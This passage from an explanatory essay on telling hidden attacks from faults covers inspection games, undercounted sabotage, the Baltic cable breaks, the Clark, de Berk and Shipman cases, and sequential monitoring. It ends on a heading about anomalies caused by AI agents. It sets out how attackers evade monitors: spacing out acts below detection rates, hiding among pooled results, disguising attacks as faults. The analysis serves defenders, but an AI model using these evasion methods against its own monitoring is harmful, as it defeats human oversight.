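The operator's most serious difficulty is that she doesn't know what the attacker stands to gain or lose. Suppose she checks 11% of stops because she thinks he would lose 90, but he would lose only 40. She needed to check 20%. At 11%, each attack brings him an average of 4.5, so he attacks whenever he can. Checking even slightly too few stops gives her no deterrence at all, so she would be wise to check well above her best estimate of the rate she needs. Checking 30% of stops costs 1.50 per stop, much less than the 5 per stop in the equilibrium, and deters any attacker who would lose at least about two and a third times what he would gain.

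The size of the possible loss also matters when she has to guess the attacker's payoffs. The formula tells her to check one stop in ten whether a missed attack costs 1,000 or a million, because her checking rate depends only on those payoffs. But with a million at stake, a wrong guess could ruin her, and checking every stop at 5 each is a small cost to avoid that risk.

A one-off attack makes the rates harder to interpret. Egypt crossed the canal once, in October 1973, and a rate of "once in 19,900 days" doesn't describe that decision. The defender can still use a probability to express her uncertainty about a single plan, but she can't test it against experience or adjust her checks after a few losses. An attacker who needs only one success can also wait. Brown and Cox describe one who strikes only when his chance of success is high enough, so a more patient attacker has a better chance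 when he acts. At the waterworks, he might wait for a storm that stops twenty pumps while only one engineer is on duty.

Many attackers don't take the defender's checks into account. Suppose vandals of this kind stop the pump once in 100,000 days. A calculating attacker can then add about one attack in 25,000 days before the total is high enough that she checks every stop. If the vandals come once in 10,000 days, she already checks every stop, and the calculating attacker stays away. The fixed base rate in the original waterworks example is therefore correct for the vandals, but it is correct for all attacks only when vandals are common enough to keep her checking every stop.

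The assumption that attacks look exactly like faults favours the attacker. Yasodharan and Loiseau (2019), in *Nonzero-sum Adversarial Hypothesis Testing Games*, study a game in which the attacker can choose among many disguises but can't copy normal behaviour perfectly. Under some further conditions, the defender's errors shrink exponentially as she collects more data, so if she can keep measuring, she will eventually detect him. However, the model fixes the probability of facing an attacker in advance, so the result doesn't predict how many attacks there will be.

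An attacker who can also interfere with normal data is harder to beat. *Detection Games Under Fully Active Adversaries* (Tondi, Merhav and Barni, 2018) models an attacker who can distort both normal signals and the ones the defender is trying to detect, up to some limit, to cause false alarms as well as missed attacks. If he can distort them enough, the defender can't reliably tell some pairs of sources apart, however much data she collects.

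Even a perfect check can come too late. *Timely inspection and deterrence* considers agreements with a critical time, the longest a violation can go undetected before the inspections have failed. The critical time might be several days for a stopped pump, but for a backdoor like the one in XZ Utils it ends when somebody first uses it. If the defender checks one oddity in ten after that, she can only learn what she has already lost.

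## Whether records of past causes undercount hidden attacks

When an operator blames a sabotaged pump's failure on an old relay, the company records a fault instead of an attack. People who presume a fault then cite those records to show that attacks are rare. The critics think this makes the argument partly circular, because the presumption helped produce the figures that support it.

### Correcting the count

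Suppose a company has records of 1,000 incidents and lists 10 of them as attacks. If its staff recognise only a share $d$ of attacks, then

$$\text{true attacks}=\frac{\text{recorded attacks}}{d}=\frac{10}{0.2}=50$$

when $d$ is 20%. The true share is 5%, five times what the records suggest. The total stays at 1,000 because the staff have already listed the other 40 attacks as faults.

This assumes that all 10 recorded attacks were real. If three of them were mistakes like the one in Illinois, where a contractor's login while on holiday was mistaken for a Russian intrusion, the corrected figure is 7 divided by 0.2, or 35.

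At the waterworks, the original rates imply about 100 recorded faults and one recorded attack in 10,000 days. If $d$ is 20%, four of those faults were actually attacks, which makes five attacks and 96 faults, and the probability of attack after a glitch is about 5% instead of 1%. But the four hidden attacks probably looked different from the recognised one. Suppose a quarter of recognised attacks leave an unfamiliar login, as before, and hidden ones never do. The login then appears in only 5% of all attacks, and its likelihood ratio falls from 50 to 10. After finding one, the operator should think an attack about 34% likely, almost the same as before the correction. After a clean log, she should think it 4.7% likely instead of 0.75%, so the undercount matters most when an anomaly shows no sign of an attack.

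Nobody can work out $d$ from the same records. Of the 188 serious telecom outages in the European figures for 2024, 15 were recorded as malicious. If operators recognised half of all attacks, the true share was 16%, and if they recognised a fifth, it was 40%. Even if none of the 25 outages blamed on storms and other natural events was an attack, the malicious share could, from the records alone, be anywhere from 8% to 87%.

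An operator can sometimes decide whether to check for an attack without knowing $d$ precisely. If recorded attacks come once in 100,000 days, the probability of an attack after a glitch is 0.1% based on the records alone. With a threshold of 0.5%, the check is worth making only if the staff recognise fewer than about one attack in five. She therefore needs evidence about whether $d$ is above or below 20%, and she can get some evidence of this kind.

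### Looking for the missing attacks

The most direct method is a random audit, in which the company has experts reinvestigate 100 of its 990 supposed faults, chosen at random. If they find four attacks, there are probably about 40 in the whole set. If they find none, the share of attacks is probably below 3%, because at 3% there would be only a 5% chance of finding no attacks in 100 random cases. That would mean at most about 30 attacks are missing and $d$ is at least 25%.

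An expert can also miss a well-disguised attack. If the expert recognises only half of the attacks re-examined in the audit, the number missing could be as high as 60, and $d$ could be as low as 14%. The audit also requires evidence to examine, which is a reason for the operator to keep the burnt-out relay and for an AI developer to keep full records of its evaluation runs.

Two independent searches can also give an estimate of $d$. Suppose an outside team reviews all 1,000 incidents without seeing the staff's conclusions and identifies eight attacks, four of which the staff had also found. The staff found half of the team's attacks, so $d$ is around 50% and the true total is around 20. Ecologists estimate fish populations in much the same way, by marking some fish and counting how many marked ones turn up in the next catch. If the same disguise fools both groups, as a careful attacker would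 intend, the estimate of $d$ will be too high and the estimated total too low.

Investigators can also reopen old cases after they catch somebody, as they did with the English doctor Harold Shipman, whose murders of patients had passed for natural deaths. Such reviews prove that the records missed some cases, but they find only those of offenders who eventually made a mistake.

Computer security has regular figures on late discovery. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) summarises the intrusions that Google's security firm Mandiant investigated in 2025. The median dwell time, the number of days an intruder was inside a network before being detected, rose from 11 to 14. It was 122 days both for espionage and for North Koreans who had got themselves hired as IT workers. Some intruders using BRICKSTORM, a hidden program that runs on network equipment, stayed for nearly 400 days. Google Cloud (2026)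 attributes the longer delays to a subset of intruders who settle in devices at the edge of a network, which often lack the usual monitoring.

These delays put a rough upper limit on how complete a year's records can be. If espionage intrusions begin at a steady rate and defenders find half of the remaining intruders every 122 days, about 42% of the intrusions that began in a given year are still undiscovered on 31 December. With a median of 14 days, the figure is under 6%. Statistics compiled at the end of the year will therefore be fairly complete for noisy crimes such as ransomware but badly incomplete for espionage.

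The actual gap is probably larger, since Mandiant's median delay covers only intruders whom somebody found. But a spy who quietly copies files may never cause an anomaly, so there may be nothing to explain away. The dwell times therefore show that defenders overlook intruders for months, but they are weaker evidence of how often defenders notice something odd and blame it on a fault.

Late discovery doesn't always correct the old records either. Many organisations delete their logs after 90 days. If they find an intruder who entered 400 days ago, they have no logs from the first 310 days of the intrusion and, as Kutscher points out, can't tell how he got in. If they blamed a crash from that period on a software bug, the
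 records will still say so. In 48% of Mandiant's investigations, someone outside the victim organisation detected the intrusion first, so many companies would have had even longer gaps without outside help.

### The Baltic cable breaks

People disagree about whether to count damage to undersea cables in the Baltic as accidents or attacks. Ships have repeatedly dragged their anchors across cables and pipelines there since 2023, and many people suspected Russia of sabotage that it could pass off as bad seamanship.

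According to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), anchoring and fishing accidents account for about 86% of cable repairs worldwide. But a crew that wanted to cut a cable secretly would drag an anchor across it, and unless somebody proved intent, the break would probably be recorded as an anchoring accident. Because such accidents are so common, an anchor would be a good disguise, and we can infer little from the 86% figure about how often anyone has used it that way.

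SIPRI's article also argues that the Baltic is different. Between October 2023 and 25 December 2024, ships there cut data cables nine times and damaged a gas pipeline and a power cable. The article adds that the ships seem to have dragged their anchors deliberately in every case. Investigators have rejected that explanation for at least one later break.

The tanker Eagle S broke four data cables and a power cable on a single day. If SIPRI's nine cuts include those four data cables, the nine cuts came from at most six independent incidents.

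Whether even six is surprising depends on the comparison class, the set of cases used to estimate the expected number. *The Finnish Intelligence Agency Skeptical That Russia Is Sabotaging Cables* (2026), a blog post that quotes the annual overview of Finland's security and intelligence service, Supo, reports that the number of cables in the Baltic has doubled in five years. Traffic has also grown because of the shadow fleet, the old and often badly maintained ships that carry Russian oil despite sanctions, and the sea is shallow enough for a loose anchor to reach the bottom.

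An invented example shows how much this could matter. Suppose past experience leads us to expect one anchor incident in such a period, but four occur. The chance of four or more is about 2%, which looks suspicious. If there are now twice as many cables and this doubles the expected number to two, the chance is 14%. If there are also twice as many badly maintained ships and this doubles the expected number again to four, the chance is 57%, and the cluster needs no special explanation.

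Supo has described the frequency of cable incidents differently over time. In March 2025 its head, Juha Martelius, called it "exceptional" for the Baltic, according to The Star's *Finland's secret service says frequency of cable incidents is 'exceptional'* (2025). Rzeczpospolita's *Rosja jednak niewinna?* reports that a year later the service considered the number normal and said that anchors had regularly broken Baltic cables this century with little press attention. Both statements could be true if the raw number is high but the number per ship and per cable is not. Supo would need to publish those rates to settle the point.

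### What investigators and courts have found

Four of the breaks have led to quite different findings.

| Date | Ship | Finding as of early November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Yi Peng 3 | Swedish accident investigators could not determine whether it was an accident or sabotage |
| December 2024 | Eagle S | The first anchor drop may have been accidental, but an appeal court ruled that the later dragging was not |
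| January 2025 | A ship that Sweden seized | Accident |
| December 2025 | Fitburg | A court convicted two of the crew of aggravated sabotage, and the captain will appeal |

The evidence for an accident is strongest in the January 2025 case. According to the Swedish Security Service's *Investigation into gross sabotage has been closed* (2025), investigators analysed the ship's black box and found video of the anchor that had dropped from its bracket. They blamed bad weather, faulty equipment and poor seamanship. In the Yi Peng 3 case, the Swedish Accident Investigation Authority could not determine the cause, as Digital Watch's *Sweden unable to determine cause of Baltic Sea cable damage* reports. Anyone who counted cases only as accidents or attacks would have to guess how to classify it.

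The Eagle S is harder to classify because the crew's conduct changed during the incident. EJIL: Talk!'s *Has the Eagle Landed?* (2026) describes how, when Finnish authorities contacted the ship after it had damaged the first cable, the crew gave false information about the anchors and sailed on, damaging four more. A district court dismissed the case in October 2025 because it thought Finland lacked jurisdiction over an accident of navigation outside its territorial waters. The Helsinki Court of Appeal disagreed on 27 August 2026. *Finland appeals court revives case against Eagle S Officers over cable breaks* (Martin, 2026) explains that the court accepted that the anchor's initial drop could have been an accident, but did not accept this of the hours of dragging after the false answer. It sent the case back for trial, though the three officers had already left the country.

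Even a conviction would not prove an attack on the cables. According to a statement from the Finnish Courts on the 2025 judgment, nobody alleged that the officers meant to damage the cables. The prosecutors accused the officers of deliberately neglecting their duties despite knowing that the anchor winch was in poor condition.

The Fitburg case comes closer to sabotage in the ordinary sense. The ship left St Petersburg on 30 December 2025 and dragged its anchor chain and anchor shank for about 130 kilometres, damaging two telecommunications cables. According to Helsinki Times' *Fitburg captain and boatswain sentenced to prison over Baltic Sea cable damage*, the crew had secured the anchor before departure and its locking mechanism worked. The court concluded that somebody had lowered the anchor before the ship left Russian waters. It also found that the captain and boatswain knew the anchor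 was dragging, and that it kept dragging for about two hours after the Finnish authorities first contacted the ship.

gCaptain's *Finnish Court Jails Cargo Ship Captain, Crew Member for Baltic Sea Cable Sabotage* (2026) reports that on 5 November 2026 the court sentenced the captain to three and a half years in prison and the boatswain to two years and ten months. Both men deny wrongdoing. The prosecutors did not claim that the captain ordered the anchor lowered or that the boatswain helped lower it, so the verdict does not establish who lowered it or why.

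Intelligence services have mostly focused instead on whether the Russian state directed the breaks. Martelius told a Finnish magazine in March 2026 that it had not, and that European intelligence services widely share this view. LRT's *Lithuanian intelligence says Baltic Sea infrastructure incidents were not sabotage* (2026) reports that Lithuanian officials also concluded that the incidents of 2023 to 2025 were accidents. The head of Lithuania's State Security Department added that his agency had not investigated them itself. Agreement among several services is weaker evidence if they rely on the same few investigations than if each investigated independently.

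Finnish military intelligence disagrees with Supo and judged in January 2026 that Russia was "likely to persist in its ambitions" to damage undersea infrastructure in the Baltic, according to Chronicle.lu's *Finland warns Russia likely to continue damaging Baltic Sea infrastructure* (2026). The Record cites critics who worry that the accident verdicts rest on wrong assumptions about seamanship, or on governments' fear of escalating the conflict with Russia.

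Supo's best argument is that Russia has motives not to disrupt the Baltic. It needs the sea open for its oil exports and receives much of its internet traffic through cables there, and the dragged anchors have damaged Russian infrastructure too. Martelius also argues that states have much more effective ways to sabotage cables. This argument is weaker, because a state that wanted to avoid blame might well prefer a clumsy method that looks like an accident. Andres Vosman, a former Estonian intelligence official quoted by LRT (2026), thinks most of the breaks were a coincidence of heavy traffic, bad ships and poorly trained crews. He doesn't fully rule out intent, because one part of the Russian state may not know what another is doing.

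The Fitburg verdict doesn't directly contradict Supo, since two sailors can commit sabotage without orders from a government. It does show that a break can be something other than an accident or a Russian operation. In at least one of the four cases, a court has found that crew members acted intentionally, but none is a proven Russian operation. Anyone who quotes a base rate for Baltic sabotage has to say whether it counts all breaks found to be intentional or only proven Russian operations.

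### Can hidden agents explain everything?

Allowing for hidden attacks also carries a risk. Someone who believes Russia cut the cables can attribute the lack of proof to Russian skill and the accident verdicts to political fear. Philosophers have discussed this problem in work on conspiracy theories.

In *Of Conspiracy Theories* (1999), Brian Keeley agrees with believers that a conspiracy theory isn't irrational merely because it predicts that evidence will be missing, since conspirators, unlike the electrons a physicist studies, try to hide evidence from investigators. But he objects that as more people investigate and find nothing, a believer has to suppose that more of them are incompetent or in on the secret. Eventually the believer has to distrust so many people and institutions that he has little reason left to believe anything he learns from others, including the facts he started with.

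This is a good objection to claims of large conspiracies, but a much weaker one to claims of small ones. If each person who knows about an attack has an independent 20% chance of exposing it, two people will keep the secret with a probability of 64%, but twenty will do so with a probability of only about 1%. Suspecting that a captain and a boatswain knew about a dragging anchor means distrusting two men, while suspecting that Moscow ordered every break and that most European intelligence services are hiding it means distrusting far more people. Those who suspect Moscow can avoid some of the difficulty by supposing that the services made an honest mistake, which is more plausible if they shared their information.

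In *When Inferring to a Conspiracy Might Be the Best Explanation* (2016), M R. X. Dentith argues that we can't assume conspiracies are unlikely before looking at the evidence. Their prior probability, or base rate, depends on how common conspiracies are in the society concerned and on what we count as one. The Baltic count, for example, changes when we replace "the crew acted intentionally" with "the Russian state gave the order".

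Dentith's argument removes a reason to be confident that attacks are rare, but it doesn't show that they are common. An undercount of unknown size could be small. A believer who says "most attacks are never discovered" is making a claim about $d$ and needs evidence for it, as does a defender of the records.

Keeley and Dentith are compatible on this. Somebody can start from a fairly high prior, as Dentith allows, and still lower it as investigations come up empty. Bayes' rule requires her to do so if those investigations could have found something. With $A$ for an attack and $E$ for the evidence she is looking for,

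$$P(A)=P(E)\,P(A\mid E)+P(\text{no }E)\,P(A\mid \text{no }E).$$

An unfamiliar login would make the operator at the waterworks much more suspicious, so a clean log has to make her at least slightly less suspicious. Her present estimate of the chance of an attack is an average of the estimates she would hold after each result, so the two results can't both raise it.

### Predictions that could prove a suspicion wrong

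An investigator can guard against this by writing down beforehand what she would expect to find under each explanation. If a ship has dragged its anchor, she would expect worn or broken equipment after an accident, and a working lock more often after a deliberate act. This test has given different results. The anchor in the January 2025 case fell because its equipment was faulty, but the lock on the Fitburg worked.

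The crew's answers on the radio are less useful for telling sabotage from negligence. A saboteur would say that the anchors were secure, but so might a negligent captain who had just realised what he had done and feared having to pay for the damage. The owners of the power cable that the Eagle S broke, for example, want about €105 million from its officers.

Other tests need more cases. If the breaks are accidents, they should become rarer when ports inspect anchors and keep unsafe ships at the quay, and they should happen more often in storms. Random inspections should find many badly secured anchors on ships that have never broken a cable. If Russia is choosing the targets, the damage should fall mainly on cables that matter to its opponents, and its timing should match political disputes more closely than the weather. Supo's observation that Russian infrastructure has also been damaged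 counts against deliberate targeting, though a state might accept a little damage to its own cables to hide its attacks.

People who explain such incidents as accidents need to make predictions too. "Poor seamanship" can explain a dropped anchor, a false answer and two more hours of dragging, but someone who accepts it every time has a theory as flexible as a conspiracy theorist's. In the Fitburg case, such a person should have said before the trial whether a working lock and drag marks leading back towards Russian waters would change his mind.

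## Judging a series of anomalies: lessons from suspicious deaths

An operator whose pumps have failed ten times can look for a cause of each failure or ask what might have caused all ten. Suppose the odds that a saboteur is at work start at 1 to 100, and each failure is 1.5 times as likely under sabotage as under ordinary wear. One failure raises the probability of sabotage from 1% to 1.5%. If she judges each failure separately, her estimate never rises above 1.5%. But if the ten failures are independent, their combined likelihood ratio is $1.5^{10}$, or about 58, which raises the probability to 37%.

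But if all ten pumps came from the same bad batch, whatever made the first failure look odd would probably make the others look odd too. Ten failures would then be only slightly stronger evidence than one.

The best-studied examples of this problem come from medicine and the courts. Patients and babies usually die of natural causes, and very few doctors, nurses or parents kill. Courts have convicted innocent people after experts treated related deaths as independent. An English doctor killed for more than twenty years while people judged each patient's death separately and accepted it as natural.

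### Sally Clark and the 1 in 73 million

Sally Clark was an English mother whose two baby sons died suddenly. In November 1999 a jury convicted her of murdering both. At her trial the paediatrician Roy Meadow testified that the chance of two natural deaths from cot death was 1 in 73 million. In cot death, also called sudden infant death syndrome or SIDS, a baby dies and investigators can't find out why.

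According to the online mathematics magazine Plus, the number came from squaring the chance of one cot death in an affluent, non-smoking family with a mother over 26, which was about 1 in 8,500. That gives roughly 1 in 73 million, but squaring is correct only if a first cot death doesn't make a second more likely. Brothers share genes and a home, so it probably does.

Ray Hill, a mathematician at Salford University, estimated that siblings of babies who die of cot death are 10 to 22 times more likely than average to die the same way. For an average family, with a 1 in 1,303 chance of a first cot death, that makes the chance of two about 1 in 130,000. Clark's family was at lower risk than average. If the same factor applied, its chance would be between 1 in 3 million and 1 in 7 million, still at least ten times the figure the jury heard.

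Even a correct figure would have answered only half of the question. Two cot deaths in one family are very rare, but so are mothers who murder two babies. Hill (2004), in *Multiple sudden infant deaths*, compared the two and estimated that double cot deaths outnumber double murders by between 4.5 to 1 and 9 to 1. Before anyone considers the medical evidence, the probability of murder is therefore between 10% and 18%, which is easily enough to justify a careful investigation but far too low for a conviction.

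Later figures from a British programme for families who had lost a baby are similar. Inquiries there identified 18 families with two cot deaths and 2 families with a probable double murder. The numbers are so small that the true ratio could be anywhere between about 2 to 1 and 80 to 1.

Some recorded cot deaths may be undetected murders, so murders may be undercounted, as attacks are. If a tenth of the double cot deaths were really murders, a ratio of 9 double cot deaths to 1 double murder would fall to about 4 to 1. The philosopher Neven Sesardić, who criticises Hill and other statisticians in *Sudden Infant Death or Murder?*, points out that the lawyers at the trial were not arguing about two cot deaths versus two murders. A baby can also die of an illness that doctors can identify, and two deaths in one family can have different causes. Hill's ratio is therefore a starting point that should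 be adjusted for the medical evidence.

In Clark's case, that evidence also had problems. *Unexpected infant death* (Byard, 2004) reports that a review found the autopsies had not always followed standard procedures and some potentially important diagnoses had changed over time. The Court of Appeal dismissed her first appeal in October 2000 but quashed the conviction in January 2003.

People in Britain often quoted "Meadow's Law", which treats a third cot death in a family as murder. An editor's note to Hill's paper traces the rule to two American pathologists, who wrote that a second cot death was improbable but possible, and a third impossible. But if the first two babies died of an undiagnosed inherited disease, a third death becomes more likely, so courts that followed the rule would convict the parents most likely to lose a third baby to natural causes.

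### Lucia de Berk and the 1 in 342 million

The Dutch nurse Lucia de Berk came under suspicion after a child died suddenly in her care. Hospital officials then searched for other deaths and resuscitations during her shifts. Police arrested her in December 2001, and in 2004 an appeal court convicted her of seven murders and three attempted murders.

Henk Elffers, the court's statistical expert, put the chance of Lucia de Berk being present at so many incidents by coincidence at 1 in 342 million. *Elementary Statistics on Trial (the case of Lucia de Berk)* (Gill, Groeneboom and de Jong, 2010) gives the data he used.

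| | Juliana Children's Hospital | Red Cross Hospital, ward 41 | Red Cross Hospital, ward 42 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All shifts | 1,029 | 366 | 339 | 1,734 |
| De Berk's shifts | 142 | 1 | 58 | 201 |
| All incidents | 8 | 5 | 14 | 27 |
| Incidents in her shifts | 8 | 1 | 5 | 14 |

If the 27 incidents had been spread evenly across all shifts, about three would have fallen in hers. Elffers assumed that every shift carried the same risk, whoever was working. For each ward he calculated a p-value, the probability that at least as many incidents as were observed would fall in her shifts by chance alone. He corrected the p-value for the children's hospital because 27 nurses had worked there, then multiplied the three results.

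Multiplying p-values makes anyone who works on several wards look guilty. A nurse with an average record has a p-value of about 0.5 on each ward. After ten wards the product is about 1 in 1,000, although nothing unusual has happened. Applying Elffers's assumptions to the combined data gives a p-value of 1 in 3.8 million.

Gill and his colleagues then dropped the assumption that all nurses face the same risk. One nurse may call a doctor sooner than another, which turns a problem into a recorded incident, and nurses don't work the same mixture of days, nights and weekends. They let each nurse have her own rate of incidents and assumed that these rates follow an exponential distribution, in which most nurses are below average and a few are far above it. With an average of 3.13 incidents in 201 shifts, the chance of 14 or more is

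$$\left(\frac{3.13}{1+3.13}\right)^{14}\approx 0.021,$$

or about 1 in 49. If 27 nurses each independently had that chance, the probability that at least one of them would reach 14 is about 43%.

The 1 in 49 figure also depends on a guess, because nobody had measured how much nurses' rates vary. Gill and colleagues call the variation in their model modest, but it implies that the rates of two randomly chosen nurses would differ at least tenfold 18% of the time. Assuming less variation would give a smaller probability. Their calculation is better evidence that the original figure was worthless than that 1 in 49 is right.

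The data were also poor. Investigators had no formal definition of an incident, relied heavily on staff memories and discarded some incidents outside de Berk's shifts. At the children's hospital, all eight incidents fell in her 142 shifts and none in the other 887. On Elffers's assumptions, the probability of this is 1 in 9 million. If staff had forgotten six incidents in those other shifts, it would be about 1 in 6,300.

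The choice of period mattered too. Elffers started from the belief that the ward had seen an unusual number of incidents, since there had been none the year before. Two years earlier there had been even more incidents, but the ward had a different name then, and the hospital director didn't tell the investigators about them.

The appeal court said it had not relied on statistical calculations. But according to Gill and his colleagues, it needed convincing proof of only one or two murders and accepted the rest because so many incidents during one nurse's shifts seemed very improbable. *Statistical issues in Serial Killer Nurse cases* (2021) attributes her acquittal in 2010 mainly to the collapse of the poisoning evidence in the case that had started the investigation.

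### How suspicion changes the count

Several medical experts said they had classified incidents as inexplicable, and therefore suspicious, because de Berk was there. The prosecution could then use the number of suspicious incidents during her shifts as evidence against her.

The Royal Statistical Society, which had objected to the use of statistics in the Clark case, commissioned a report on this problem, *Healthcare serial killer or coincidence?* (Green, Gill and colleagues, 2022). It describes a hypothetical ward with 1,000 patients a year where deaths double, perhaps because the patients are sicker or there are fewer staff. A new nurse, who has killed nobody, happens to have arrived just before the increase.

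Experts who don't know which deaths happened after she arrived would call 10% of the deaths suspicious. Experts who do know, and suspect her, would call 15% of the deaths after her arrival suspicious and 5% of those before it.

| | All deaths | Called suspicious, fair count | Called suspicious, biased count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year before the nurse arrived | 100 | 10 | 5 |
| Year after | 200 | 20 | 30 |

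In the fair count, suspicious deaths double, as do all deaths, but in the biased count suspicious deaths rise sixfold. A standard test of whether the suspicious share of deaths rose gives a p-value of 0.59 for the fair count and 0.0068, or about 1 in 150, for the biased one. The experts needed to shift their standard by only five percentage points in each direction to produce this difference.

Green and colleagues recommend that pathologists decide which deaths are suspicious before they learn who was on duty. Some American pathologists object that the circumstances of a death are always potentially relevant to its cause. They are sometimes relevant, but the court will hear about them anyway, and if the pathologist has already used them, the court counts the same evidence twice.

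A comparison can be unfair even when the experts are blinded. In another invented example from the report, a nurse works mostly mornings, when more patients die. If investigators ignore the time of day, the link between her presence and the deaths has a p-value of 0.017, which scientists would usually call significant. If they account for the time of day, the p-value rises to 0.38. Real causes can be harder to guess. When deaths rose on an English ward for newborn babies, a statistician worked out when the increase began, and a doctor recognised the date as the one when the supplier of milk formula changed. Hospital managers may also find it easier to suspect one nurse than their own staffing decisions, so the report recommends a panel of experts independent of the hospital.

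One prominent English case is still in dispute. Lucy Letby is serving 15 whole-life terms for murdering seven babies and trying to kill seven more. *CPS decision not to charge Lucy Letby over six more babies upheld* (Henrys, 2026) reports that she was twice refused permission to appeal in 2024. The Criminal Cases Review Commission, which can send possible miscarriages of justice back to the appeal courts, is reviewing her convictions. *Lucy Letby Convictions Face Review Call After Expert Witness Disclosure Concerns* (IBTimes UK, 2026) reported on 20 November that her lawyers had asked for an urgent review.

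### Harold Shipman, one death at a time

In 2000 a jury convicted the family doctor Harold Shipman of murdering 15 patients, and investigators suspect that he killed as many as 250. He gave healthy people lethal doses of sedatives, changed their medical records to make them look ill, and signed death certificates. Anyone who asked about a particular death would therefore find an ordinary explanation that Shipman had written himself, much as Jia Tan supplied innocent explanations for the errors in XZ Utils.

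The deaths looked much stranger together. A long series of old women dying quickly at home in the afternoon is reason to suspect their doctor, even though one such death is not. Between 1974 and 1998 Shipman certified about 236 more deaths at patients' homes or on his practice premises than expected from a comparison with other local doctors. His patients died unusually often between 1 pm and 6 pm. About 60% of them reportedly died within half an hour, compared with 23% of the other doctors' patients.

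Other doctors eventually noticed how many of his patients were dying. The police investigated in 1998 but found too little evidence to charge him. They caught him after learning that somebody had altered patients' wills in his favour.

### How to keep a running count

A health service could compare every doctor's deaths with the expected number each month and investigate whenever the p-value fell below 5%. But an ordinary doctor would eventually fail that test by chance, because it is repeated every month. The sequential probability ratio test avoids this by updating a single likelihood ratio as data come in and comparing it with limits set in advance.

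Suppose a doctor's patients normally die at a rate of two a month, and we want to detect a doubling to four. The steps are as follows.

1. Choose the error rates. Here we accept a 5% chance of a false alarm and a 10% chance of missing a real doubling.
2. Work out the limits. The upper one is $0.90/0.05=18$, and the lower one is $0.10/0.95\approx 0.11$.
3. Start the ratio at 1. After a month with $x$ deaths, multiply it by that month's likelihood ratio, which is $2^x e^{-2}$.
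4. Raise an alarm if the ratio reaches 18. If it falls to 0.11, accept the normal rate and start again. Otherwise, wait for the next month.

| Month | Deaths | Multiply by | Running ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 2.17 | 2.2 |
| 2 | 3 | 1.08 | 2.3 |
| 3 | 5 | 4.33 | 10.2 |
| 4 | 2 | 0.54 | 5.5 |
| 5 | 4 | 2.17 | 11.9 |
| 6 | 4 | 2.17 | 25.8 |

The alarm came in the sixth month. No single month was remarkable, since an ordinary doctor would have five or more deaths in about one month out of nineteen. But there were 22 deaths over the six months when we expected 12, and a total at least that high would happen by chance only about 0.6% of the time.

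If two deaths a month really is the normal rate, an innocent doctor's ratio has at most a 1 in 18 chance of reaching 18 in one unbroken count, however long the count lasts. Each restart after a clearance creates another chance of a false alarm, so a service that monitors doctors for decades needs a higher limit.

Spiegelhalter, Grigg and colleagues (2003), in *Risk-adjusted sequential probability ratio tests*, applied the method to the deaths of Shipman's patients aged 65 and over. They adjusted the expected number of deaths for the patients' risk, and found that the test could have raised an alarm in 1985 or 1997, depending on the data and on which doctors they compared him with. The first date was thirteen years before his arrest and the second only one, so the choice of comparison can matter more than the mathematics of the test.

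### What an alarm is worth

*Following Shipman*, a pilot study that used a related chart, shows how many innocent doctors such monitoring would flag. The researchers set the chart to detect 97% of doctors with a specified increase in deaths, with a 5% rate of false alarms. Of 1,009 family doctors, 33 crossed the alarm line, including Shipman. Poor data or a large number of patients in nursing homes or hospices probably explained most of the other 32. With a stricter limit, the charts flagged Shipman and 11 others.

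A health service should expect far fewer than one murderer in every 33 alarms, because the researchers who found that ratio knew that Shipman was in their data. If the other doctors in the study were typical, monitoring 30,000 innocent doctors would produce about 950 alarms.

A higher limit would prevent most of the alarms caused by chance. In the invented example, raising it from 18 to a million would delay the detection of a real doubling in deaths from about four months to about eighteen months. If the extra deaths are murders, the delay would mean roughly 28 more victims. A higher limit would prevent far fewer of the alarms caused by unfair comparisons. An innocent doctor whose patients die 50% more often than expected, because many of them live in a nursing home, would typically reach 18 in about three years and would eventually reach any limit.

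*Statistical methods for healthcare regulation* (Spiegelhalter and Grigg, 2011) allows for extra variation between healthcare organisations and treats continuous monitoring as one of several tools for regulators, alongside deciding whom to inspect. Green and colleagues put the odds that a given medical practitioner is a serial killer at about one in millions. If the odds are 1 to a million, the ratio of 25.8 in the example raises the probability of murder to only about 1 in 39,000. Inspecting the records is still the right response to an alarm, because it may reveal bad care, bad data or, occasionally, evidence of murder such as an altered will.

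An American judge drew this distinction in 1988, in the trial of Jane Bolding, an intensive care nurse. She had been the primary nurse during 57 cardiac arrests, while no other nurse had more than five in comparable periods. An epidemiologist put the chance of this happening by coincidence at 1 in 100 trillion. The judge acquitted her because the evidence showed only that she had been present.

The same procedure would have helped in the cases of de Berk and Shipman. Before looking at the records, investigators should decide which events count, what to compare them with, how large an increase they are looking for and when they will stop. They should then pool all the events that qualify, including those that already have an ordinary explanation, and investigate further if the result triggers an alarm. At the waterworks, the operator would count every pump stop, whoever was on duty, and compare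 the rate with that for pumps of the same age.

If a strange run of events made an investigator suspicious, she should also test the suspicion on new events, because she would otherwise count the coincidence that caught her attention as evidence. But a saboteur may stop when he notices her interest, and she may then have to rely on physical evidence from the old events.

### An attacker who spaces out his acts

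An attacker who works slowly can stay below the rate that a running count is designed to detect, like the saboteur who breaks only a few extra pumps a year. If a doctor in the example kills fewer than about ten patients a year on top of the 24 who die naturally, the ratio tends to fall, and the test will usually clear him.

The health service could test for a smaller increase in deaths, but it would need much longer to find one. Suppose a doctor kills one patient every two months, which raises deaths by 25%. A test designed for exactly that increase, with the same upper limit of 18, takes about 50 months to raise an alarm, by which time he has killed about 25 people. A doctor who kills two patients a month sets off the original test after about four months, when he has killed seven or eight people, about a third as many.

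The more sensitive test also raises more false alarms. It will eventually flag any doctor whose patients die even 13% more often than expected, and a doctor could easily reach that rate just by having a few nursing-home residents as patients.

Attackers can also hide among other people's results. Since 2004, British patients have registered with a practice instead of an individual doctor. If six doctors share a practice with 12 natural deaths a month, a doctor who kills two patients a month raises the practice's total by only 17%. Even a test designed to detect that increase would take about eighteen months to find him, and he could move to another practice before then.

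A killer who controls how often people die may have less control over how the deaths look. Suppose that 23% of natural deaths are quick, as they were among the comparison doctors' patients, and that all of the slow killer's murders are quick. His one murder every two months would raise the share of quick deaths from 23% to 38%. A sequential test of that share would take about 19 months to detect him, compared with 50 months for a test that only counts deaths. He could avoid detection by varying his methods, but he would have to know which details the investigators were comparing.

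## Anomalies caused by AI agents in 2026

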